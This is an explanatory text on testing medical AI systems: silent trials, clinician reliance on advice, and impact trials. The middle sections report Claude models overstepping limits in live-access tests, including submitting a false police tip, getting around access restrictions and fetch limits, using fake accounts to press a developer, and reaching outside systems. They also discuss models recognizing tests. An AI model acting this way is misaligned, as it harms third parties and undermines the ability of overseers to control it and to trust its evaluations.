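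A hypothetical clinic is comparing two systems. In 10,000 letters, system A makes 300 minor errors and no serious ones. System B makes 100 minor errors and one serious one, which the clinic considers as bad as 150 minor errors. Measured in minor errors, the total harm is 300 for A and 250 for B, so B is slightly better. But the clinic doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a test on 5,000 letters. There is a 61% chance that B makes no serious error in that test, in which case it appears to do a third as much harm as A. Yet that result is also compatible with a true rate of up to six serious errors in 10,000 letters. At that rate, B's serious errors alone would be as bad as 900 minor errors, three times A's total harm.

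The weight is also doubtful, because net benefit treats 100 serious errors as exactly 100 times as bad as one. A clinic can notice and correct one mixed-up biopsy result, but if a software fault mixes up 100 in one night, the staff who would normally catch such errors could not keep up, and the result may be much more than 100 times as bad.

The clinic should therefore leave catastrophic errors out of the sum and set a separate limit for them. It should report how many letters it tested and the highest error rate compatible with the result, instead of reporting only that it found none. It can also test for these errors deliberately, for example with letters about two patients who have the same name. Such tests can show that an error is possible and what triggers it, but not how often it will happen in ordinary work. If the highest compatible rate is still above the limit, a better average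 score does not justify going ahead. The clinic can test more letters or change the system so that the error cannot reach a patient, for instance by having the software link to biopsy results instead of copying them.

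## Running the system on live cases without showing its output

Everything the skin clinic has learned so far comes from old referral letters. Its next step is to run the system on new letters as they arrive and hide the output, so that patients get the care they would have had anyway. Researchers call this a silent trial, or shadow mode.

### How to run a silent trial

1. Freeze the system according to its written specification, and change nothing until the trial ends.
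2. Connect it to live data by the route it will use later. A tidy export prepared by a researcher would hide the faults that the trial is for.
3. Hide the output from everyone who treats the patients or sorts the letters. A separate team keeps the log.
4. Establish each patient's diagnosis without reference to the system's predictions.
5. Compare the results with criteria set before the first letter arrived, for speed and completeness as well as accuracy.

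While the output is hidden, the system may assign a high risk to a patient whom the dermatologist has put on the routine list, and the team that keeps the log may feel obliged to speak up. The clinic should decide in advance how to handle such disagreements, for example by having one senior doctor review them and call in anyone in clear danger. Each call changes that patient's care, so the testers have to report how many there were.

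### What stored data cannot show

A stored record can make a result look available earlier than it was. A blood test may carry the time the nurse drew the blood, although the result came three hours later, so a model tested on that record gets the result three hours before a live system could. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the problems that past data hide, along with differences between the research data feed and the hospital's live feed, and changes in the patients. A correct prediction can also come too late to inform the decision.

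STEP is software for running silent trials in pathology departments. It searches for new cases on a schedule, submits each microscope slide to the model and records whether the run succeeded and how long it took. It identifies each job by slide and model version, so it does not process the same slide twice when searches overlap. The department can count failed runs and late results, and compare the cases the software found with those it should have found.

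Ordinary accuracy figures leave those losses out. Suppose a referral system catches 95% of the cancers in the letters it processes, but one letter in ten never reaches it or gets its result too late. If those letters are like the rest, the system catches only about 86% of all cancers in time.

A small clinic can find out whether the system runs reliably on live letters long before it can measure accuracy. In three months, a clinic with 1,000 referrals a year gets about 250 letters and perhaps five cancers. Five cancers are too few to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, so the clinic has to rely on its stored letters for that. But if all 250 letters get a prediction in time, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1.2%. It can also compare the predicted risks with those for the stored letters. If the average has jumped from 2% to 6%, the clinic can tell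 that something has changed without waiting for biopsy results.

### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. Many cases resolve on their own, but some need surgery. Doctors often follow the child for years with repeated ultrasounds, and sometimes with painful tests that involve radiation. The model used the ultrasound images to estimate whether a kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery.

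From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on their scans and recorded its predictions. The table covers the version of the model that used only images.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans set aside from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same 523 scans after a repair | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
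| Second silent trial, 711 scans, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the lost accuracy.

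Testing on scans held out from the original data could not have revealed this fault, because those scans came from the same JPEG files. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, the model flagged every scan, so anyone who counted the flags could have seen the problem within days, without knowing any outcomes.

Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the old and new scans together. Like the Ottawa investigators after refining their rules, they needed new patients for an independent check, so they ran a second silent trial. The AUC recovered fully, but the specificity did not. The team had chosen a cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. On the new patients it caught 99%, but it also flagged nearly half of the scans without an obstruction. Only about one flag in five was correct, a problem that a hospital looking only at the AUC would have missed.

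The second trial was also smaller than its number of scans suggests. Its 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from 28 children, and only six of the scans were of girls, so the reported sensitivity of 100% in girls is unreliable.

### What published silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, covers 2015 to 2025. The reviewers identified 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. Campanella and colleagues give the number of countries as 16. Hospitals may run many more silent trials without publishing them, but 75 is a small number for a decade in which researchers published tens of thousands of new prediction models.

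Nearly all the articles reported technical measures such as the AUC and positive predictive value. Far fewer reported checking the system's outputs against what clinicians on site found, and these checks varied in thoroughness. The reviewers also found relatively little about how staff would work with the system or whether anyone had consulted them. Terms and descriptions differed so much that the trials are hard to compare.

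A silent trial tests the system in the place and at the moment of use. Reporting only an AUC wastes much of that advantage and adds little to what an external validation already shows.

Health care has no formal guidelines for silent trials, and the reviewers want some. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the Toronto paper, goes further in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), where she says the team would like silent trials to become mandatory for adopting AI tools in medicine. She leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent trials.

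The review describes how teams run these trials but does not measure whether patients do better where hospitals run them. The case for requiring the trials therefore depends on examples like Toronto's and on the low risk to patients. It is a reasonable case, since a few months of logging can reveal a fault that makes a model useless. But the guidance should come before the requirement, because otherwise a developer could comply by reporting only an AUC.

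### Outcomes that existing care has already shaped

A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the output, since nobody sees it. It also measures the system against outcomes that partly result from current care.

Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Their doctors, who can't see the flags, treat 40 of the 60 in time. The trial records 20 patients who deteriorated and a positive predictive value of 20%, although the model was right about 60. A correct flag can also look wrong because doctors did nothing, since some conditions enter the record only if a doctor looks for them. If the referral system flags a melanoma that nobody biopsies during the follow-up, the trial counts the flag as a false alarm.

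In Toronto, the outcome was the surgeons' decision to operate, so the model learned to agree with those surgeons and the trial tested how well it did. If they operated on some kidneys that would have healed without surgery, a model that copied their decisions would still score well.

The best protection is an outcome that does not depend on treatment. Campanella and colleagues have an easier case with EAGLE, the model that STEP ran at three institutions, because it predicts whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation, which a genetic test can confirm or rule out. Where no such test exists, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring something earlier that correlates with the outcome. For the patients who might deteriorate, that could be a fall in blood pressure before anyone starts treatment. Independent experts can also review the cases where the system and the doctors disagree, without knowing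 which judgement is the system's.

### Why an agent is harder to test silently

An advisory system's work ends when it gives its answer, but an agent may have to act on the responses it gets. Suppose the clinic's agent reads a letter, asks the family doctor for a missing photograph, studies the reply and books an appointment. In a silent trial the software records the request for a photograph but does not send it. A dermatologist can judge whether the request was sensible, but no reply comes, so the trial cannot test what the agent would have done with one.

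The silent trial therefore faithfully tests only the first action of a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 82% of tasks without an error. But the trial can support the 98% figure only for the first step. The agent may well do worse on later steps, because it takes them in a situation that its earlier actions created. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into actions with serious effects.

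### A test with live access is not silent

Testers could get around this by letting the agent take real actions and instructing it to do no harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its models live internet access in some internal tests and described what went wrong in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

In a test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip about seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases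 and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police found it in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No investigator had acted on the tip, but this was because of how the police handled spam, not because of any safeguard in the test.

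Anthropic also reported that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The company has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

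The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

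These tests measured general and hacking abilities and gave the agents far more freedom than a referral agent needs, so the rates do not carry over to a clinic. The lesson about design still applies to a clinic, which has to block actions through the agent's permissions because a list of forbidden actions will always leave something out.

### Three substitutes for live action

A simulated environment lets the agent finish the task. The clinic builds a copy of its booking system, fills it with invented patients and has software or staff play the family doctors. It can include rare but dangerous situations, such as two patients with the same name, and repeat them as often as it likes. But the simulated doctors behave as the clinic imagines, and may not send the wrong photograph or reply after three weeks, as real doctors do.

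The simulation also has to be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August and scanned, finding the fourth case, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Testers should therefore check from outside the simulation that it is isolated before they start, and not count on finding a connection in the logs afterwards.

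With read-only access, the agent can search the clinic's real records, open old letters and follow up what it finds, so the trial covers every step before the first one that would change something. This suits an agent that mostly gathers information. Reading can still do harm. Two of the four kinds of action in Anthropic's October report were ways of fetching data the model was not supposed to reach, and a search sent to an outside website can reveal a patient's name. Read-only access should cover only the records the task needs.

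Replay tests the agent on past cases with known outcomes. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the testers compare it with what the staff did. The record shows the real consequences of the agent's choices only until the first disagreement. If the agent and staff agree 90% of the time at each step, only about 35% of ten-step cases match to the end, and at 50% agreement fewer than one in 1,000 do, and the cases that match are probably the easy ones.

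Statisticians can partly correct for this with off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* recommends alongside silent trials. Among the cases where staff did what the system would have done, they give more weight to those where staff rarely made that choice. If staff requested a photograph for one in five letters of a certain kind, each of those letters counts five times, for itself and for the four without a request. This works only if the record contains the reasons for the staff's choice. If they asked for photographs because a family doctor sounded worried on the telephone, and nobody recorded that, the weights will be wrong. In long tasks, statisticians also have to multiply the weights from each step, until a handful of cases determine the result.

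For the referral agent, the clinic would do best to start with replay, which takes few resources and exposes gross errors of judgement. It can then use simulation to test whole tasks and rare dangers, and read-only access to live letters to check that the real connections work. None of these methods shows the real consequences of the agent's own actions, which the clinic can learn only by granting the agent authority in small amounts.

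### Models that recognize a test

Large AI models may detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes increased signs of this. A clinical score calculated on paper produces the same result whether or not anyone is checking it, so medicine has no existing remedy for this problem.

Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognized that it was being tested. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the tests that followed the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A model may also behave badly even when it has reason to think the situation is real. When Anthropic edited a transcript from the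 earlier incidents to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

Ordinary live cases help because they contain few signs of a test. A real letter has a patient's history and a doctor's typing errors. The clinic can make the silent trial look exactly like later use to an advisory system, since the system does the same thing in both. An agent may still notice signs of a test, such as bookings that never appear and messages that nobody answers.

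Ordinary cases also rarely put the system in the situations that matter most. The problems in Anthropic's tests mostly began when a restriction kept Claude from finishing a task. Months of routine referrals may include no such situation, and if the clinic writes special letters to create one, it is again using invented cases, which the model may recognize.

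## Measuring what people do with the advice

After the silent trial, the clinic displays the system's output, and the dermatologist reads this advice before making decisions about patients. Nobody can calculate the accuracy of those decisions from the accuracy of the system.

Suppose the system flags 95 out of 100 cancers and a dermatologist working alone would flag 90. If the dermatologist puts patients on the urgent list only when both flag them, the two together may catch as few as 85. If a flag from either is enough, they may catch all 100, but with more false alarms. Real users seldom follow such simple rules. They may ignore good advice, follow bad advice or misread it, and someone asking a chatbot questions may leave out the most important symptom.

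*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. So people can do better with a system's help and still do worse than the system would have done by itself.

### Probabilities and recommendations

How people use advice depends partly on its form. The Wells score for a blood clot in the leg is usually an assistive rule, which adds up points for findings such as a swollen calf or recent bed rest to give the doctor an idea of how likely a clot is. The Centor score for sore throat counts signs of bacterial infection, such as fever and pus on the tonsils. In its directive form, it ties each total to an action, such as not prescribing antibiotics when the score is low.

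Doctors can combine a probability with whatever else they know, but they then have to decide what to do. A recommendation takes less effort to follow, even when it is wrong.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares the two forms of one model in one Dutch hospital. The model predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery from seven findings, and the team had adjusted it to the hospital's patients. The first study randomized 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients in under two years. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation, with no suggested treatment. The other group worked as usual.

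The anaesthetists who saw the risks gave more preventive drugs, especially to high-risk patients, so the researchers would have reported a success if they had measured only prescribing. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 52% received two or more preventive treatments, compared with 23% when anaesthetists did not see the risks. But nausea or vomiting was about as common in both groups, at 68% and 69%. Across all patients, the rates were 41% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

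Kappen and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may not have been accurate enough (its AUC was 0.68), the anaesthetists may still have given too few drugs to the patients at highest risk, or the drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in earlier trials. Anaesthetists without the model already gave more drugs to patients at higher risk, so the model could make less difference. The trial tested the model, the prescribing and the drugs together, so it could not separate their effects.

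Interviews and a survey gave some idea of why the anaesthetists had trouble using the advice. They found a bare percentage hard to use because they normally made this decision by intuition. They also had to weigh it against factors the model did not include, such as a patient's risk of side effects from a particular drug.

The team then added a recommended treatment to the predicted risk. In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) compared care before and after this change in 1,483 patients. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of half a drug more, and this time nausea became less common (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). If 43% of patients would otherwise have had nausea, as in the first study, this would be a drop to about 31%.

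The second study had no control group over the same period, and 34 of its 42 attending physicians had been in the first trial and had received its results, which may have made them more willing to prescribe. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement came from the recommendation. Kappen and colleagues consider it a plausible cause, because prescribing and nausea both changed most in the patients at highest risk.

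The skin clinic must also choose whether its system displays "3% risk of cancer" or "urgent list". A study of one display does not show how dermatologists would use the other, so the clinic should choose the display before the study and include it in the frozen specification.

### Members of the public using chatbots

A chatbot's user also decides what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that user has no medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

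The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
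|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the participants who used the models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

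The table shows two separate losses, the first between the scenario and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The second loss is between the model's reply and the participant's answer. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

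The usual tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from people. A developer who tests an advisory system on simulated users may therefore miss failures that occur with real ones.

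The participants were healthy people reading a script, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model may recover part of the first loss by asking about symptoms the user has not mentioned, so these percentages should not be taken to describe today's chatbots. But higher accuracy on the full scenarios could not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, and participants using them scored at least 60 points lower. A developer has to repeat the test with people to find out whether a new model has closed that gap.

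### Judges and a risk score

Trained professionals who receive a finished recommendation may also use it in ways that are hard to see. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail. Some judges receive the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

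*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomized trial of such a score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, which are interim for Dane County.

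| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42% | 48% |

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the Dane County judge's decisions matched the recommendation more often when the judge had seen it. The judge still released 705 people in each group, because some people who would have gone free had to post bail and as many who would have had to post bail went free. Since equal totals can hide an effect like this, researchers need to compare the advice with the decision in each case.

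The second row also shows why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. The Dane County judge followed the recommendation in 75.5% of cases but would have made the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. The score therefore accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement.

When the score recommended release, Utah judges released 20% of people without seeing it and 28% after seeing it, so even judges who saw the recommendation usually demanded bail. One possible reason the effect on releases was clearer than in Dane County is that Utah's judges decided from a file, whereas lawyers in Dane County could add information at a hearing. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore such tools, so adopting them has done little to reduce bail and detention.

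It is harder to establish whether the judges decided better with the score. Records show whether police rearrest someone a judge releases, but not what someone required to post bail would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the randomization. Because people were assigned to the two groups by chance, the share who would commit no new crime if released should be about equal in both. Each of these people either goes free on a signature or faces unnecessary bail, so if the share who go free and commit no new crime is one percentage point higher in one group, the share who face unnecessary bail must be one point lower.

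In the 2020 data, 52.4% of people in the group without the score went free and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 points, well within the range of chance. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error. They also did not find that the judge was reliably right when overriding the recommendation. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

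Imai and colleagues conclude that whether the shift towards release in Utah was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. The greater that harm, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

### What a first live study should record

A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about a system's users from a small trial, before it runs a large one to test the system's effect on patients. At the skin clinic, three dermatologists might use the system for three months while a colleague watches the results and can switch it off. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting such early live studies, asks researchers to describe how people used the system and what errors occurred, as well as how accurate it was. In that spirit, the clinic should keep the following log.

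| What to record | At the skin clinic |
|---|---|
| Unaided decision | The list the dermatologist would choose without the advice, for at least a sample of letters |
| Overrides | Each letter whose final list differs from the advised one, and in which direction |
| Reasons | A choice from a short menu, with room for a comment, entered at the time |
| Time taken | From opening the letter to choosing a list, with and without the advice |
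| Errors followed | Wrong advice that the dermatologist accepted |
| Errors caught | Wrong advice that the dermatologist rejected |
| Correct advice rejected | Overrides that made the decision worse |
| Near misses | Mistakes that got past the dermatologist but that someone else stopped before they affected the patient |

The reasons clinicians give for overriding the advice are often the most useful part of the record. In the 1995 ankle trial, clinicians who overrode the rules for badly swollen ankles caught fractures that the rules would have missed. If several dermatologists override the system because a letter mentions a transplant, the developers learn that the system underrates transplants as a risk factor. If they override it because the urgent list is full, the problem is a shortage of urgent appointments rather than a fault in the system.

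The time spent on each letter matters. A system that saves no time may still be worthwhile if it prevents mistakes, but a busy clinic will soon stop using one that adds two minutes to every letter. A dermatologist who accepts the advice five seconds after opening a two-page letter has probably not read the letter.

The clinic can count overrides from the first day, but it can't tell whether an override caught an error or rejected correct advice until the patient is diagnosed. It also has to follow up patients on the routine list, or it will miss cases where staff accepted "routine" advice that was wrong. Near misses appear in the log only if staff report them, so the clinic should make clear that nobody will be punished for reporting one.

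The same log works for an agentic system whose actions a person must approve, if it records each proposed action instead of the advised list. Few studies of medical agents supply this information. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 such studies and found that researchers assessed clinicians' oversight and the effect on workflow less consistently than accuracy.

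### Telling healthy reliance from blind acceptance

A high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. To tell these apart, the clinic should calculate the acceptance rate separately for correct and incorrect advice. For example, two hypothetical dermatologists might each receive advice on 1,000 letters, with the advice correct for 900 and wrong for 100.

| | Dermatologist A | Dermatologist B |
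|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 855 of 900 (95%) | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| Accepts wrong advice | 95 of 100 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Accepts advice overall | 95% | 89.5% |
| Final decision correct | 86% | 91.5% |

Dermatologist A accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice, so A's overrides are no better than random, and A's final decisions are less accurate than the system's own 90%. Dermatologist B overrides the system twice as often as A, and B's final decisions are more accurate than the system's. A manager who judged the two by overall acceptance would mistakenly rate A above B.

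When there are only two options, overriding wrong advice corrects the decision, and overriding right advice makes it wrong. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake. B's overrides correct a mistake in 60 of 105 cases, and A's in 5 of 50.

That test treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but at this clinic one delayed cancer counts as much as 49 wasted urgent appointments. A dermatologist who moves patients from the routine to the urgent list therefore does more good than harm if more than 2% of them have cancer. For example, moving 100 patients is justified even if 97 of them don't have cancer. Moving patients from the urgent to the routine list is justified only if fewer than 2% of them have cancer, so the clinic should report the two directions separately.

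As in Dane County, the clinic also needs to know what its dermatologists would have decided without the advice. It can ask them to choose a list before they see the advice, then let them change their choice. Comparing the two choices shows how often the advice leads dermatologists to correct a mistake or to make one. But choosing first takes time and may make them more reluctant to change their answer, so the results may not apply to a clinic where the advice appears at once. The clinic could instead hide the advice for a random share of letters. This is closer to normal use, but dermatologists may apply what they have learned from the system to the letters without advice, which would make its effect look smaller.

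The acceptance rate for dangerous advice is the hardest figure to obtain, because a good system rarely gives any. If 2% of referred patients have cancer and the system misses 5% of those cancers, it advises "routine" for a patient with cancer about once in 1,000 letters. A three-month study of 250 letters will probably contain no such case.

The clinic can fill this gap with a test on old letters, where no patient is at risk, by replacing some of the correct advice with wrong advice. The planted errors should be rare, since people who find a mistake in every second letter will soon check everything. With 50 errors among 1,000 letters, three dermatologists who split the work and spend a minute on each letter would need less than six hours each. If they catch 40 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The clinic should treat this estimate as optimistic, because people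 may be more alert in a test than in routine work.

If the dermatologists catch too few errors, the clinic can try telling them each patient's confirmed diagnosis when it comes in. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that such feedback helps people judge the accuracy of both the AI's advice and their own decisions. The clinic would then have to repeat the test. It would also have to continue the feedback in everyday use, because dermatologists who stop hearing about their mistakes may go back to accepting the system's errors.

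## Running a trial of the effect on decisions and outcomes

The clinic can learn from the log of a small live study how its dermatologists use the advice, but it needs an impact study to learn whether patients end up better off. Accuracy is a poor guide to the result of an impact study. One Canadian team ran the same trial on two equally accurate rules and got different results.

### The same campaign for two rules

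Doctors use the Canadian C-Spine Rule to decide which patients need a neck X-ray or scan after an accident. In validation studies its sensitivity was 99%, about the same as the Canadian CT Head Rule's for brain scans.

*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) describes the neck trial, which covered 11,824 patients at 12 emergency departments. The team paired hospitals of the same type with similar imaging rates, and a computer randomly picked one from each pair for a campaign to introduce the rule. After a year of ordinary care, doctors at the six chosen hospitals agreed to follow the rule, attended a one-hour class and received pocket cards and posters. Anyone who ordered neck imaging had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form, or give a reason for overriding it, before the imaging department would process the request. Doctors at the six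 control hospitals received nothing and did not know they were in a trial.

The team ran the head trial in the same departments with the same kind of campaign. The neck results in the table come from Stiell and colleagues, and the head results come from *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* (Curran, Brehaut and colleagues, 2013).

| Share of patients sent for imaging | Year before | Year after | Change in points |
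|---|---|---|---|
| Neck, campaign hospitals | 61.7% | 53.3% | −8 |
| Neck, control hospitals | 52.8% | 58.9% | +6 |
| Head, campaign hospitals | 62.8% | 76.2% | +13 |
| Head, control hospitals | 67.5% | 74.1% | +7 |

Neck imaging fell at all six campaign hospitals and rose at all six controls. The campaign's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 14.5 percentage points, which is much larger than the fall alone. The team then removed the forms and posters and kept tracking imaging for another year without telling the hospitals. The rate stayed at 53.1% at the campaign hospitals and rose to 61.7% at the controls, so the doctors seem to have changed their habits.

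The trial provides less evidence about safety. The neck rule correctly flagged all 23 important injuries for which doctors had filled in the form, but with so few injuries, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 85%. None of the patients doctors sent home without imaging turned out to have an important injury. Stiell and colleagues had also planned to measure length of stay, patient satisfaction and costs, but their funder cut the budget, so they showed that the rule changed a decision but not how much patients benefited.

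Brain scanning rose in both groups. The campaign failed to produce the intended reduction, but the trial does not establish that it increased scanning, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.16). A hospital that compared only its own scanning rates from before and during the campaign would have blamed the campaign for a rise of 13 percentage points, although scanning rose about half as much in hospitals without the campaign.

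### Why the head rule did not reduce scanning

One explanation is that the campaign hospitals had little scanning left to cut. The validation study had suggested that doctors could safely scan as few as 62.4% of patients, and these hospitals started at 62.8%. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, the protocol for an Australian trial, also raises this possibility. Having little left to cut would explain why scanning did not fall, but not why it rose at least as much as in the control hospitals. The campaign hospitals ended up scanning 76% of patients, so they had plenty of room to do better than the controls.

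Doctors misread about one form in six in both trials, so misunderstanding of the rule does not explain the difference either. But doctors overrode the rule more often in the brain scan trial. They ordered the scan despite a negative result on 141 of 909 forms (16%), compared with 40 of 1,672 forms (2%) for neck imaging. Doctors filled in a form only when they ordered imaging, so the forms cannot show how often either rule led doctors not to order it.

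The investigators suspected that scanning had become so easy that crowded departments found it quicker to scan patients and send them home than to examine them thoroughly. Many doctors also felt they could bypass the form without consequences. Chance may have played a part too, because a single odd hospital can change the outcome of a trial with only six pairs. One campaign hospital saw almost twice as many patients as before and scanned 94% of them, while one control hospital tripled its scanning rate from an unusually low 22%.

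Curran and colleagues later interviewed eight of the 150 doctors from the campaign hospitals. Seven considered the evidence for the rule strong, so another lecture on its accuracy would have achieved little. All eight talked about difficulty remembering the criteria or remembering to use them. Five mentioned ready access to scanners, and five said a patient's emotional state influenced how they used the rule. The doctors disagreed about whether scanning saved time. One said each scan added an hour or two to the patient's stay, while another said ordering one freed a bed sooner.

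Only three of the eight interviewees mentioned fear of missing a brain injury, which is an obvious explanation. The interviews are weak evidence because they took place years after the trial and covered only the head rule, so they cannot show why the same campaign worked for the neck rule.

Here the departments, the training and the form were the same, but the results were opposite. A hospital should therefore not assume that its staff will use a new AI system well just because they used the last one well.

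### Studies without a control group

Other hospitals appear to have had more success with the head rule. *Implementation of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (2018) reports on 13 emergency departments in southern California that treat members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. Clinical leaders endorsed the rule, doctors received training, and the hospitals built it into their ordering software. Across 44,947 visits, the estimated share of patients scanned fell by 5.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 8.1). The raw share fell less, from 33.9% to 30.1%, so the larger figure presumably comes from the study's statistical model. The share of scans that found an injury rose by 2.3 points, as one would expect if doctors were skipping the least useful scans.

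The study had no control hospitals. It used an interrupted time series, in which analysts project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened after the change. This method can allow for a steady trend but not for another change at about the same time, such as new publicity about radiation, which could make the effect look larger or smaller than it was. In the Canadian neck trial, a before-and-after comparison would have missed about 40% of the effect, because imaging was rising everywhere else.

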